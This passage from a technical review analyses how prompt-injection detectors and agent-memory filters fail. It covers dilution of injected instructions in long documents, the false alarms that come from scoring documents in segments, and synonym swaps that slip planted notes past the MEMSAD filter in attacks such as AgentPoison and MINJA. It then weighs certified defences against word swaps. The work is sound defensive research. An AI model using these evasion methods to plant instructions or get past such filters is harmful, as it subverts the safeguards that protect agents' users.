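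This seems to conflict with Biswas's result, in which ordinary documents lowered the score although nobody had chosen them for that purpose. Training may explain much of the difference. Hashmi and colleagues trained their detector partly on attacks surrounded by harmless text in emails and other documents. ProtectAI-v2 did much better on standalone attack prompts, missing only 13.6% of them in one set.

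In the early 2000s, many spam filters scored an email by how often its words had appeared in earlier spam and in legitimate mail. Spammers responded with a similar kind of padding, adding ordinary words to their messages, and researchers named this tactic the "good word attack".

### What carries over to embeddings

ProtectAI-v2 and Prompt Guard 2 run the text through a transformer and classify the resulting internal representation, much as the BERT classifiers in the TextFooler experiments did. The email detector uses word and character counts without computing a text embedding.

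The email detector's results about direction and margin also apply to embeddings, because a linear classifier does the same calculation on an embedding as on a list of word counts. The exact effect of padding may differ, though, because no number in an embedding corresponds to a single word, and attention can let the padding change how the other words are represented. A transformer's output can also depend on whether a passage makes sense, while word counts stay the same when the words are reordered.

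Biswas's results come from models that are closer to text embeddings but were trained to separate attacks from harmless text. A general-purpose encoder has no such training, so the fall from 0.523 to 0.070 does not predict how much a cosine similarity would fall.

### When surrounding text causes false alarms

Harmless text can also make a harmless message look like an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts about security, AI instructions and similar topics. A DeBERTa transformer they had trained as a detector flagged 38.3% of them. When they surrounded 333 of the prompts with other text, the same detector flagged 79.6% of those. The two rates are not exactly comparable because the padded prompts are only a sample of the full set.

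Two other format changes had similar effects. Wrapping the prompts in the kind of structured data that software tools return caused false alarms on 71.9% of them, and adding an official-looking prefix caused false alarms on 91.8%. Across all three changes, a TF-IDF detector had a false-alarm rate of 79.2%, up from 40.9% on the full set of unchanged prompts. ProtectAI-v2, at a threshold of 0.5, had a rate of 45.3%, up from 21.6%. Detectors based on word features and on transformers therefore both reacted to the format of a text as well as to the request it contained.

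This fits the rise Biswas found with meaningless padding. It also means a system can't compensate for dilution just by lowering its threshold, since some surrounding text pushes harmless messages over the threshold.

### Instructions in long documents

Real documents can be hundreds of times longer than the ones in Biswas's study. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on papers, CVs, code and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. One detector, which classified documents by their embeddings, missed every injected instruction in all eight datasets and never raised a false alarm, which suggests it labelled everything as clean.

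This is unsurprising given the padding formula. Suppose someone adds a 100-token instruction to a 9,900-token paper, and the embeddings of the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.1. If the embedding averages over all tokens, the formula gives the altered paper a similarity of 0.99995 to the original. By the limit on score changes from the first section, the added instruction can change any cosine score by at most about 0.01.

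Averaging can't explain every failure. A DeBERTa detector from Protect AI also missed every instruction, but models of this type often process only the first 512 tokens. If this one did, it may never have processed the attack.

Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of the attacks, but on the four datasets of synthetic documents it flagged between 41% and 95% of the clean ones. PIShield, a detector that uses a language model's internal representation, came closest to a useful balance. It raised no false alarms on those datasets, but the share of attacks it missed ranged from 13% in computer code to 85% in emails.

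### Scoring a document in segments

Detectors can also split a document into segments, as search engines do with chunks, and use the highest segment score for the whole document.

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested their detector, DeFuse, which looks for instructions that take effect only when a later condition is met. DeFuse moves a 15-word window through the document five words at a time, turns each window into a vector built from word embeddings, and scores that vector with a linear classifier. In 100-word documents, the instruction's position made almost no difference, whereas the passage's position did matter in the search experiments.

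The cost is that every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. The researchers kept the threshold fixed and tested documents of increasing length:

| Words in the document | Windows in a clean document | Clean documents flagged | Chance that an attacked document outscores a clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 0.9999 |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 0.9996 |
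| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 0.9986 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 0.9978 |

At 2,000 words, the detector's threshold was too low, so it flagged every clean document. Attacked documents still nearly always scored higher than clean ones.

If each window has a probability p of causing a false alarm, and the windows are independent, a clean document with N windows is flagged with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1% and 398 windows, the formula gives a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. Real windows overlap and come from the same document, so they are not independent, and the measured false-alarm rate rose more slowly than the formula predicts. The 6.4% rate at two windows implies a p of about 3.3%, which would give a rate of 45% at 18 windows, but the measured rate was 30.6%.

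The remedy is a stricter threshold for longer documents. By the formula, flagging only 5% of clean 2,000-word documents means allowing a false alarm in about one window in 7,800. A threshold that strict could miss many attacks, but in this test DeFuse caught 96.8% of them even with a threshold high enough to flag none of the clean 2,000-word documents. But the attacks came from the same generator as its training data. When Szczepaniak and colleagues tested wording that the detector had not seen in training, it caught 88.0% of the attacks in 100-word documents and raised false alarms on 4.7% of clean ones. They did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

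A threshold chosen for one collection can fail badly on another. The researchers set a threshold to flag 5% of a set of business emails. The same threshold flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports, which had a median length of 6,690 words. When they cut all the documents to 100 words and reset the threshold on the emails, the rates fell to 8.5% and 5.5%, so most of the excess came from the documents' length rather than their subject.

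They also tried general-purpose sentence encoders in place of the word embeddings. With the same kind of linear classifier, the chance that an attacked document would score higher than a clean one was 0.997 for mpnet and 0.996 for BGE, close to the 0.9997 for word embeddings. A text embedding can evidently reflect an injected instruction when the text is about a sentence long. The embedding detector in *LongPIBench* failed when it had to find one in a whole paper, but length may not be the only reason, because the two studies used different attacks.

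False alarms add up when a detector checks a web page in segments. *WAInjectBench* (2025) estimates that a detector with false alarms on 2.48% of text segments would flag about 15.5% of clean pages, at an average of 6.7 segments per page. This estimate assumes independent errors and was not measured on whole pages.

In *LongPIBench*, Liu and colleagues also found no segment size at which any detector did well on both missed attacks and false alarms. For most detectors, smaller segments reduced missed attacks but caused many more false alarms.

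Detectors work better when developers train them for this use and set their thresholds on whole pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a detector, built on a small language model, that scores overlapping 512-token windows and uses the highest score for the page. With a threshold chosen to limit false alarms, it flagged 0.83% of clean pages in raw HTML, 0.88% in a plain-text format and 1.24% in the simplified outline that browsers provide for screen readers. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. If half of the test pages contained attacks, those scores imply that the detector caught about 97% of the attacks in raw HTML and 83% to 84% in the other two formats.

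## Synonym swaps against a similarity filter for an agent's memory

Many AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, keep a long-term memory of notes about preferences, appointments and past work, and search it whenever a new request arrives. An instruction injected into this memory can outlast the document that carried it. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), attackers target this memory because notes persist across sessions and agents retrieve them without checking where they came from.

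MEMSAD, a defence published in May 2026, is meant to keep planted notes out of an agent's memory. It embeds each new note and rejects it if it is unusually similar to users' past questions. The test used a memory of 1,000 synthetic notes, such as reminders and calendar entries, and the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. For each question, the agent retrieved the five notes with the highest cosine similarity.

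The tests covered three attacks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the first two. In AgentPoison, someone who can write to the stored collection plants a few notes designed to match any question that contains a chosen trigger phrase. In MINJA, the attacker only sends the agent queries, which lead it to store the malicious notes itself. The third, InjecMEM, plants notes with broad wording meant to match many questions. Without a filter, the agent retrieved a planted note for 100% of the targeted questions under AgentPoison, 14% under MINJA and 7% under InjecMEM.

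### How the filter scores a note

MEMSAD keeps a list of recent questions and calculates a new note's cosine similarity to each. The note's score combines the highest similarity and the average, weighted equally. The threshold is the mean score of 50 ordinary notes plus two standard deviations. In the main tests, it was about 0.48.

The filter is based on the idea that a planted note has to resemble the target question, or the agent will never retrieve it. But a useful ordinary note also resembles the questions it answers, so the threshold has to suit the questions users ask. There were no false alarms in the main test. In a separate test of the threshold calibration, false-alarm rates were 9% and 14% even with well-matched questions, and over 95% with random ones.

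Whether the filter catches AgentPoison's notes depends on the list of questions. The notes have a similarity of about 0.45 to ordinary questions and 0.78 to questions that contain the trigger. The filter caught none of the notes with ordinary questions in the list ("plain calibration"). It caught all of them with triggered questions, but a defender would not normally have those before the attack began.

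### Why a lower score should cost the attacker

Suppose the filter used only the highest similarity, and the question closest to the planted note was the one the attacker was targeting. The filter's score would then be the cosine between the note and that question, which is also the score the agent uses to rank the note. An edit that lowered the filter's score by 0.05 would therefore lower the ranking score by the same amount. MEMSAD proves this for continuous changes by showing that the two scores have the same gradient, and concludes that an attacker can't reduce the risk of detection without lowering the note's rank.

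The conclusion is too strong, because a note's rank also depends on the other notes in memory. Suppose the fifth-best note already in memory scores 0.40 against the question, and the filter's threshold is 0.48. A planted note that scores between 0.40 and 0.48 gets past the filter and into the top five. If the note starts at 0.49, its score only has to drop by a little over 0.01.

MEMSAD's actual score also includes an average, which weakens the link further. An edit might raise a note's similarity to the target question by 0.01 while lowering its average similarity to the whole list by 0.05. The combined score would then fall by 0.02 even though the note had become easier to retrieve. The author argues that the link survives if the gradients of the two parts don't oppose each other too strongly, but even then a particular edit can raise one part and lower the other. The strict result therefore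 holds only for a filter that uses the highest similarity alone.

### Synonym swaps as the exception

MEMSAD presents synonym swaps as a loophole because a swap makes the embedding jump instead of moving gradually. The paper argues that swaps help the attacker because the note keeps its place in the search results if each swap moves the embedding only a tiny distance. If one swap moves the embedding by at most ε (epsilon), then r swaps move it by at most rε. By the same inequality as the general limit on score changes in the first section, neither the filter's score nor the retrieval score can then change by more than rε.

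To test this, the author simulated an attacker who knows the filter's threshold and has a list of just over 60 synonym pairs. The program chose the swaps that most lowered the filter's score while keeping the note in the top five:

| Attack | Caught before swaps (plain calibration) | Swaps per note | Change in similarity | Reported evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0% | 4.2 | −0.01 | 100% |
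| MINJA | 40% | 3.8 | −0.02 | 80% |
| InjecMEM | 20% | 5.1 | −0.01 | 100% |

The swaps did not reduce how often the agent retrieved the planted notes, partly because the program rejected any swap that would have pushed a note out of the top five.

The author puts ε at 0.004, so 5.1 swaps can change a score by at most 0.02. That limit is small enough to keep a note's rank, but it also means the swaps can get a note past the filter only if it scored less than 0.02 above the blocking threshold.

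Swaps therefore succeed because a note has a small decision margin at the filter and a larger one in the search results, not because of the jump itself. If the filter used only the highest similarity, a swap would lower both scores by the same amount, as a gradual change would.

### What the evasion rates count

An evasion rate of 100% doesn't mean that the filter caught every note before the attacker swapped words. According to one figure caption in the appendices, the filter did detect all the original notes, and the swaps then produced the 80% to 100% evasion. That would require nearly every note to have started within 0.02 of the threshold, but AgentPoison's notes, with a similarity of 0.78 to triggered questions, were far from the threshold.

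The reported evasion rates, 100% for AgentPoison, 80% for MINJA and 100% for InjecMEM, make more sense if they include notes that the filter would have missed without the swaps. Under plain calibration, the filter already missed 100%, 60% and 80% of the three attacks' notes, respectively, so the swaps would have added 0, 20 and 20 percentage points.

Another appendix directly compares detection before and after swaps, using triggered questions for AgentPoison. It shows the same three differences, although the filter starts from much higher detection rates for two of the attacks:

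| Attack | Plain calibration, if evasion counts all missed notes | Direct comparison in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| MINJA | 40% → 20% | 100% → 80% |
| InjecMEM | 20% → 0% | 20% → 0% |

A third set of results also points to a small effect. The published calibration figures imply that ordinary notes' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.043, so raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean raises it by about 0.02. This has the same effect as lowering every note's score by 0.02. In a memory of 200 notes, the higher threshold left detection at 100% for AgentPoison (with triggered questions) and MINJA, and cut it from 40% to 20% for InjecMEM.

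The author also states that the filter is certain to catch any note whose similarity to the target question exceeds that of every ordinary reference note by a set amount, here 0.08. According to the paper, MINJA's notes still met this condition after the swaps, with a lead of 0.13. If the guarantee were sound and applied to all of these notes, none could have evaded the filter, let alone 80%.

The swaps thus most likely let through about a fifth of the MINJA and InjecMEM notes. For InjecMEM, these were all the notes the filter had been catching. The main test used only 10 MINJA notes and 15 InjecMEM notes, so the swaps may have got two of the first and three of the second past the filter. The percentages in the direct comparison are all multiples of 20, so it probably used five notes per attack, as the author's comparison of encoders did. A change of 20 points there would then be a single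 note.

Even if a note passes the filter, the attack succeeds only if the agent acts on it. The author gave the original notes to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, along with tools such as email and a calendar. AgentPoison caused a harmful action in 48% of 50 trials. MINJA and InjecMEM, the two attacks that the swaps helped, caused none.

### How far a swap really moves the embedding

The value of 0.004 is hard to believe as a distance between embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, it corresponds to a cosine above 0.99999 between the note's embeddings before and after a swap. Embeddings move far more in other measurements.

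Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker (2023), in *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders*, replaced verbs and adjectives with WordNet synonyms in three collections of sentences. With Sentence-BERT, an older encoder, the average cosine similarity between the original and altered sentences after one swap was between 0.916 and 0.964, depending on the collection. Those cosines correspond to distances of 0.41 and 0.27, or roughly 70 to 100 times the value assumed for MEMSAD. After three swaps, the cosines were 0.79 to 0.89.

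MEMSAD's encoder also responds strongly to synonyms. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.828 between sentences and their synonym-swapped versions, although its printed examples are only a few words long. For longer texts, *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025) replaced a quarter of the tokens in AG News texts with words that fit the context. The cosine was about 0.91 under all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a close relative of MEMSAD's encoder. That is a distance of 0.42 for around 11 swaps in a typical text, whereas 0.004 per swap would allow only 0.04.

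MEMSAD's synonym pairs may be closer in meaning than these replacements, and its notes may be longer than some of the test sentences. But differences of this size suggest that 0.004 is the typical change in a score per swap, not the distance the embedding moved. Five swaps that together lower a score by 0.02 would average 0.004 each.

If so, the swaps may have moved the notes a long way in directions that hardly affected their similarity to the questions. The limit of 0.02 would then be only the most this search achieved with this word list, and other swaps could change the similarity more. Under the general limit, the cosines that Mahajan and colleagues measured after three swaps would allow a score to change by as much as 0.46 to 0.65. A real attacker could use only a small part of that range, because a large fall in similarity to the target question would also push the note out of the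 search results.

The margin also depends on the encoder. Across six encoders, MEMSAD caught between 0% and 100% of the original InjecMEM notes. A synonym swap that gets a note past the filter with one encoder may therefore be unnecessary with another and fail with a third.

### Character patterns and combined defences

MEMSAD+, an extension by the same author, adds a test that does not use embeddings. The test counts short runs of characters in a note and measures how much their frequencies differ from those in ordinary notes. MEMSAD+ rejects a note if either this difference or the similarity score is too high. Synonyms usually have different spellings, so a swap that hardly changes the similarity score can still change the character counts.

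Adding the character test raised detection of the swapped InjecMEM notes from 0% to 40%, and of the unswapped ones from 20% to 60%. Swaps therefore lowered detection of InjecMEM notes by 20 percentage points with or without the test. The test seems to have picked up something unusual in InjecMEM's wording, perhaps because the notes came from only eight templates. Detection of the swapped MINJA notes stayed at 80%.

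The simulated attacker chose swaps only to lower the similarity score. An attacker who knew about the character test could look for swaps that lowered both scores. Each swap changes the character counts substantially, which might even help this attacker, since the change can go in either direction.

The comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the character test, which matters because almost everything an agent stores is harmless. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured false alarms for four other memory defences on ordinary conversations. One defence, which used a language model to judge each retrieved note, withheld at least one note for 14.9% of questions. This did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the agent's answers, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

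The MEMSAD paper recommends a combined defence that rejects a note if MEMSAD flags it, if it is too similar to a set of 16 fixed test questions, or if it lacks a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the system adds to legitimate notes. This defence reportedly caught every original note from all three attacks with no false alarms, as did the watermark check alone. Synonym swaps should not defeat the watermark check, because they don't add the pattern.

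However, the watermark check can't catch notes that an agent stores automatically without running the check, as happens with MINJA. The paper credits MEMSAD with catching MINJA's notes in that case. But MEMSAD caught 40% of them and the fixed questions caught 7%, so together they could have caught at most 47%.

Checking or rewriting notes with a language model is slower but does not depend on a similarity margin. GPT-4o-mini identified all 20 planted notes from each attack and flagged none of the 50 ordinary ones, though the planted notes contained explicit commands that made them easy to recognise. It took about 1.2 seconds per note, compared with roughly a thousandth of a second for MEMSAD. Mem0, a memory system that uses a language model to rewrite notes before storing them, reduced AgentPoison's retrieval rate from 100% to zero because the rewriting removed the wording that the attack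 had optimised.

An attacker doesn't need synonyms to get past filters that judge each note separately. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that split a false claim among several plausible notes, and others that plant an instruction for the agent to follow only later, such as when it prepares a monthly report. Checks made before storage blocked many direct attacks but were much less reliable against these two kinds, because each note looked harmless when the agent stored it.

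## Defences that train for or prove stability under word swaps

Detectors and memory filters are designed to recognise manipulated texts, but developers can also make the target model itself less sensitive to word swaps. Some of these defences come with a proof that every altered version in a defined set gets the same label as the original, including versions that a failed attack never tried. Researchers call this property certified robustness.

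The set of allowed changes usually consists of word swaps. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) let each word stay or change to one of its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in a word-embedding space. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight alternatives, the sentence has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 quintillion, so a proof has to cover them all without running the classifier on each one.

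An older method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each number in a word's vector with a range wide enough to include the values for all the word's allowed substitutes. It then calculates the range of values each layer could output. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for any other, no allowed swap can change the label. The ranges tend to be too wide, so IBP often can't certify texts that are safe.

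### Limiting how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud's method calculates a growth bound for each input number, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in that number, whatever the text. Suppose a classifier gives one label if its score is above zero and another if it is below, and each word's vector has two numbers. Let the growth bounds be 2 for the first number and 1 for the second. A swap that changes the numbers by 0.1 and 0.2 can then change the score by at most

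2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4

If one word swap can change a classifier's score by at most 0.4, a text with a decision margin of 0.5 is safe from any single swap. If the attacker can make three such swaps, the limit rises to 1.2, which exceeds the margin. The bound then no longer proves that the text is safe, even if no combination of the three swaps would change the label.

To make the limits smaller, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all the growth bounds to the training loss, so the classifier learns to fit the labels while keeping its response to each input number small. On IMDb film reviews, this lowered the sum from 96.5 to 45.3 for a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, and from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional network (CNN).

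The last step would be to compare the limit with each test text's decision margin and count the texts that pass. Bouri and Saoud don't report this count. They call a result of 84.3% on IMDb "certified robust accuracy", but it is the accuracy that remained after one attack. For the BiLSTM, they calculate the growth bounds only for the final step in each direction. A proof for a whole review would have to carry the bounds through every earlier step too.

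*S-GBT*, a follow-up from June 2026, also limits curvature, which is how fast the slope can change. Its limit on the change in the output is the growth-bound limit plus a positive term for curvature. The added term makes the guarantee looser, although the paper describes it as tighter. The growth-bound limit already uses the steepest slope possible anywhere, so it holds without the curvature term. Any benefit must therefore come from training, which may produce a smoother classifier.

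Both papers tested their classifiers on film reviews from IMDb and on questions from Yahoo! Answers, sorted into ten topics. The table gives accuracy before and after PWWS, the attack that takes its replacements from WordNet:

| Dataset and classifier | Ordinary training | IBP | Growth bounds | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT after attack, as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, CNN | 89.7% → 0.6% | 81.7% → 75.9% | 90.2% → 76.3% | 79.4% → 80.3% | 63.8% |
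| IMDb, BiLSTM | 89.1% → 0.2% | 77.6% → 67.5% | 89.6% → 76.8% | 88.4% → 86.1% | 76.1% |
| Yahoo!, CNN | 72.6% → 6.8% | 63.1% → 54.9% | 72.8% → 66.2% | 63.3% → 88.6% | 56.1% |
| Yahoo!, BiLSTM | 74.7% → 12.2% | 54.3% → 47.3% | 73.0% → 67.0% | 66.4% → 88.0% | 58.4% |

In three of the four rows, S-GBT appears to do better under attack than on ordinary texts because the paper attacks only texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly. The growth-bound figures, repeated from the 2025 paper, seem to count all texts. Multiplying S-GBT's two percentages gives its accuracy under attack across all texts, shown in the last column, which is lower than that of growth bounds in every row. The same is true for the other two attacks in the paper. The reported gain of up to 23.4 points therefore probably comes from this difference in counting. S-GBT also loses up to 10 points of accuracy on ordinary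 texts.

Training with growth bounds alone barely lowers accuracy on unaltered text, and it is fast. For the BiLSTM, one pass through the IMDb training data took 25 seconds with growth bounds and nearly five minutes with IBP. The method did less well on S4, a newer kind of sequence model, where accuracy under three attacks ranged from 42.6% to 52.6%.

The method does not yet cover large transformers. Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy for "BERT" under TextFooler, up from 10.3% without a defence. But BERT is a fixed first stage that supplies token vectors to a smaller classifier, and the growth bounds cover only that classifier. Because of attention, one swap can change BERT's vectors for every token in the text, and the method does not limit the size of those changes.

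### Averaging over random synonyms

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's score for a text with the average score of many randomly altered copies. It works with a transformer because it needs only the model's outputs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, used it to build CertDR, a defence for rerankers. In each copy of a document, CertDR replaces every word with a random choice from a list of its near neighbours, which can include the word itself.

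The proof relies on synonyms having similar lists. Suppose an attacker changes "film" to "movie", and the two words' lists share 90% of their entries. Then 90% of the random copies of the altered document could equally have come from the original. If scores run from 0 to 1, the average score can rise by at most 0.1. After three such swaps, the shared fraction of copies is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the average score can rise by at most 0.27.

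CertDR certifies a ranked list rather than a single label. If the tenth document's average score exceeds the eleventh's by more than the largest rise that word swaps can cause, no swap can move a lower-ranked document into the top ten.

This is a hard test to pass, because Wu and colleagues let the attacker swap every word. In a passage of 58 words, the average length in their test, the score could rise by 0.44 even if each word's list shared 99% of its entries with the list of its replacement. With a BERT reranker and 200 queries, CertDR certified these shares of the ranked lists:

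| Protected positions | Long documents | Short passages |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| Top five | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Top ten | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Top 20 | 0% | 3.0% |

Smoothing also made ordinary search worse. On long documents, MRR@10 fell from 44.3 to 36.4 points, and to 22.6 if the reranker had not been trained on altered copies. Certification is also slow, since it requires scoring 1,000 copies of a document instead of one. The average scores are still estimates, so the gap between two documents' scores must also be large enough to cover an error of 0.086.

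Wu and colleagues also attacked the certified lists with PRADA, which raised the rank of 40.0% of the long documents, compared with 96.7% without a defence. This is consistent with the proof, which allows a document to climb as long as it stays out of the top ten. But only 3.0% of 200 queries had a certificate for the top ten, so the 40.0% seems to come from only six queries.

### Hiding words at random

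*RobustMask* smooths by hiding words instead of replacing them. Each copy of a document shows a random selection of its words and has a mask symbol in place of the others. If every word the attacker changed is hidden, the copy is identical to one made from the original. The average score can therefore rise by at most the share of copies in which a changed word is visible. If the document has T words, of which the attacker changed R, and each copy shows k words, that share is

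1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from T. For a 50-word passage with two changed words, this gives:

| Words hidden | Words visible | Largest possible rise in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 20 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.19 |

Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but leaves the model fewer words to judge by. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the attacker changes more words. If the attacker changes 15 of the 50 words, the score could rise by 0.85 even with 90% of the words hidden.

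RobustMask reports certifying more than 20% of candidates in the top ten against changes to as much as 30% of their text. It also reports certifying the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. But the printed formula multiplies the largest possible rise in a document's score by an extra factor, the probability of drawing one particular selection of unmasked words. For five unmasked words out of 50, that probability is about one in 2.1 million, so the formula would certify a ranking with almost any gap between two documents' scores.

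A simple example shows that the factor is a mistake. Suppose each copy of a two-word document shows only one of its words, and a ranker scores a copy 1 if it shows the attacker's new word and 0 otherwise. Changing one word raises the average score from 0 to 0.5, but the printed formula limits the rise to 0.25. *CluCERT* (2025), which applies smoothing to large language models, derives the limit for text classification without the factor. RobustMask's certified percentages are therefore unreliable.

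Its attack tests don't depend on the formula, and they are encouraging. The tests used queries from TREC DL 2019, a search benchmark, and two models, a BERT reranker and the encoder BGE. These are the attacks' success rates for the top ten:

| Model and attack | No defence | 60% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, PRADA | 78.6% | 33.3% | 23.8% |
| BERT, keyword stuffing | 92.9% | 33.3% | 11.9% |
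| BGE, PRADA | 35.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| BGE, keyword stuffing | 97.6% | 14.3% | 0.0% |

Hiding 60% of the words lowered the BERT reranker's MRR@10 on ordinary MS MARCO passages only from 34.3 to 34.1, while CertDR lowered it to 31.9. BERT's original training on masked words probably helps it rank passages with hidden words. The paper's main comparison of ordinary search quality stops at 60%, so it is less clear how much the strongest setting lowers that quality. Averaging 50 copies per document ranked about as well as averaging 200, but even 50 copies require 50 times as many model runs.

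### Training rankers on attacked documents

Adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training data. It does not prove that the model is stable under word swaps, but it leaves the finished model as fast as before. Plain adversarial training tends to reduce ordinary search quality. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces PIAT, a method intended to avoid this. PIAT jointly minimises the model's ranking error on ordinary passages and the change in its ranking when some of the passages have undergone a synonym attack. Measuring that change requires no relevance labels, so the model can learn from passages that nobody has judged.

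The choice of how to measure a changed ranking matters. If a passage jumps from last place to first, every other passage moves down by only one, and a measure that compares the overall distribution of scores may hardly register the jump. PIAT worked better with measures that compare the order of the whole list. The table gives results for a BERT reranker on MS MARCO passages, with the best of these measures for PIAT:

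| Defence | MRR@10, ordinary passages | MRR@10 under attack | Attacks that raised a passage's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 32.3 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms in the training data | 37.1 | 33.2 | 63.2% |
| CertDR | 32.0 | 30.3 | 56.9% (certified lists only) |
| Plain adversarial training | 37.4 | 34.5 | 55.1% |
| PIAT | 38.9 | 37.3 | 36.1% |

PIAT had the best result in every column and even slightly improved ordinary search, so it is a better practical choice than CertDR for a search engine that expects this kind of attack. Most of the added work comes before training, when the attack has to run on ten passages for each of 100,000 queries. However, Liu and colleagues tested PIAT against the same kind of attack that produced its training examples. A different attack might do better, and PIAT doesn't guarantee a limit on how much better.

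### Edits outside the proof

A certificate covers only a defined set of edits. The guarantees from growth bounds, S-GBT and CertDR hold only if the attacker replaces words one for one with similar words, so they don't cover padding or a paraphrase that reorders a sentence. CertDR builds on SAFER, an earlier smoothing method that certifies a classifier's labels against swaps from a fixed list of synonyms. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, a BERT classifier with SAFER kept only 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly less than BERT without a defence. One likely reason is that TextFooler chooses its words from a different list.

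The lists can also contain words that should change the label, since few neighbours in a word-embedding space are true synonyms. If "fast" and "slow" are on each other's lists, a classifier can be certified on a review of a delivery service only if it ignores the difference between them. High certified accuracy would then partly reflect insensitivity to meaning.

Masking doesn't need a list, because its limit holds whatever the new words are. Its certificate still doesn't cover padding, since it compares the original and altered texts position by position, and one word added at the start shifts all the others. RobustMask's keyword-stuffing test put new text at the start and cut the same amount from the end to keep the length fixed. This changes nearly every position, so the certificate would rarely apply, even though the defence worked in practice.

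Deleting random words, as *AdaptDel* (2025) does, is better suited to added text, because deletion can reduce a padded passage and the original to the same text. But the guarantee would cover only very short additions. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, only about 5% of the randomly shortened copies lose all of a 28-word addition, so the average score could change by up to 0.95. For longer padding, splitting documents into chunks is more practical, though it has no proven guarantee.

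A certificate that covers replacement by any word also covers edits that reverse the meaning. Replacing "good" with "dreadful" in "The film was good" should change the label, so a classifier certified against every one-word change to that sentence must mislabel one of the two versions. Masking can give a correct certificate only when enough other words support the same label, as they often do in a long review but rarely in a single sentence.
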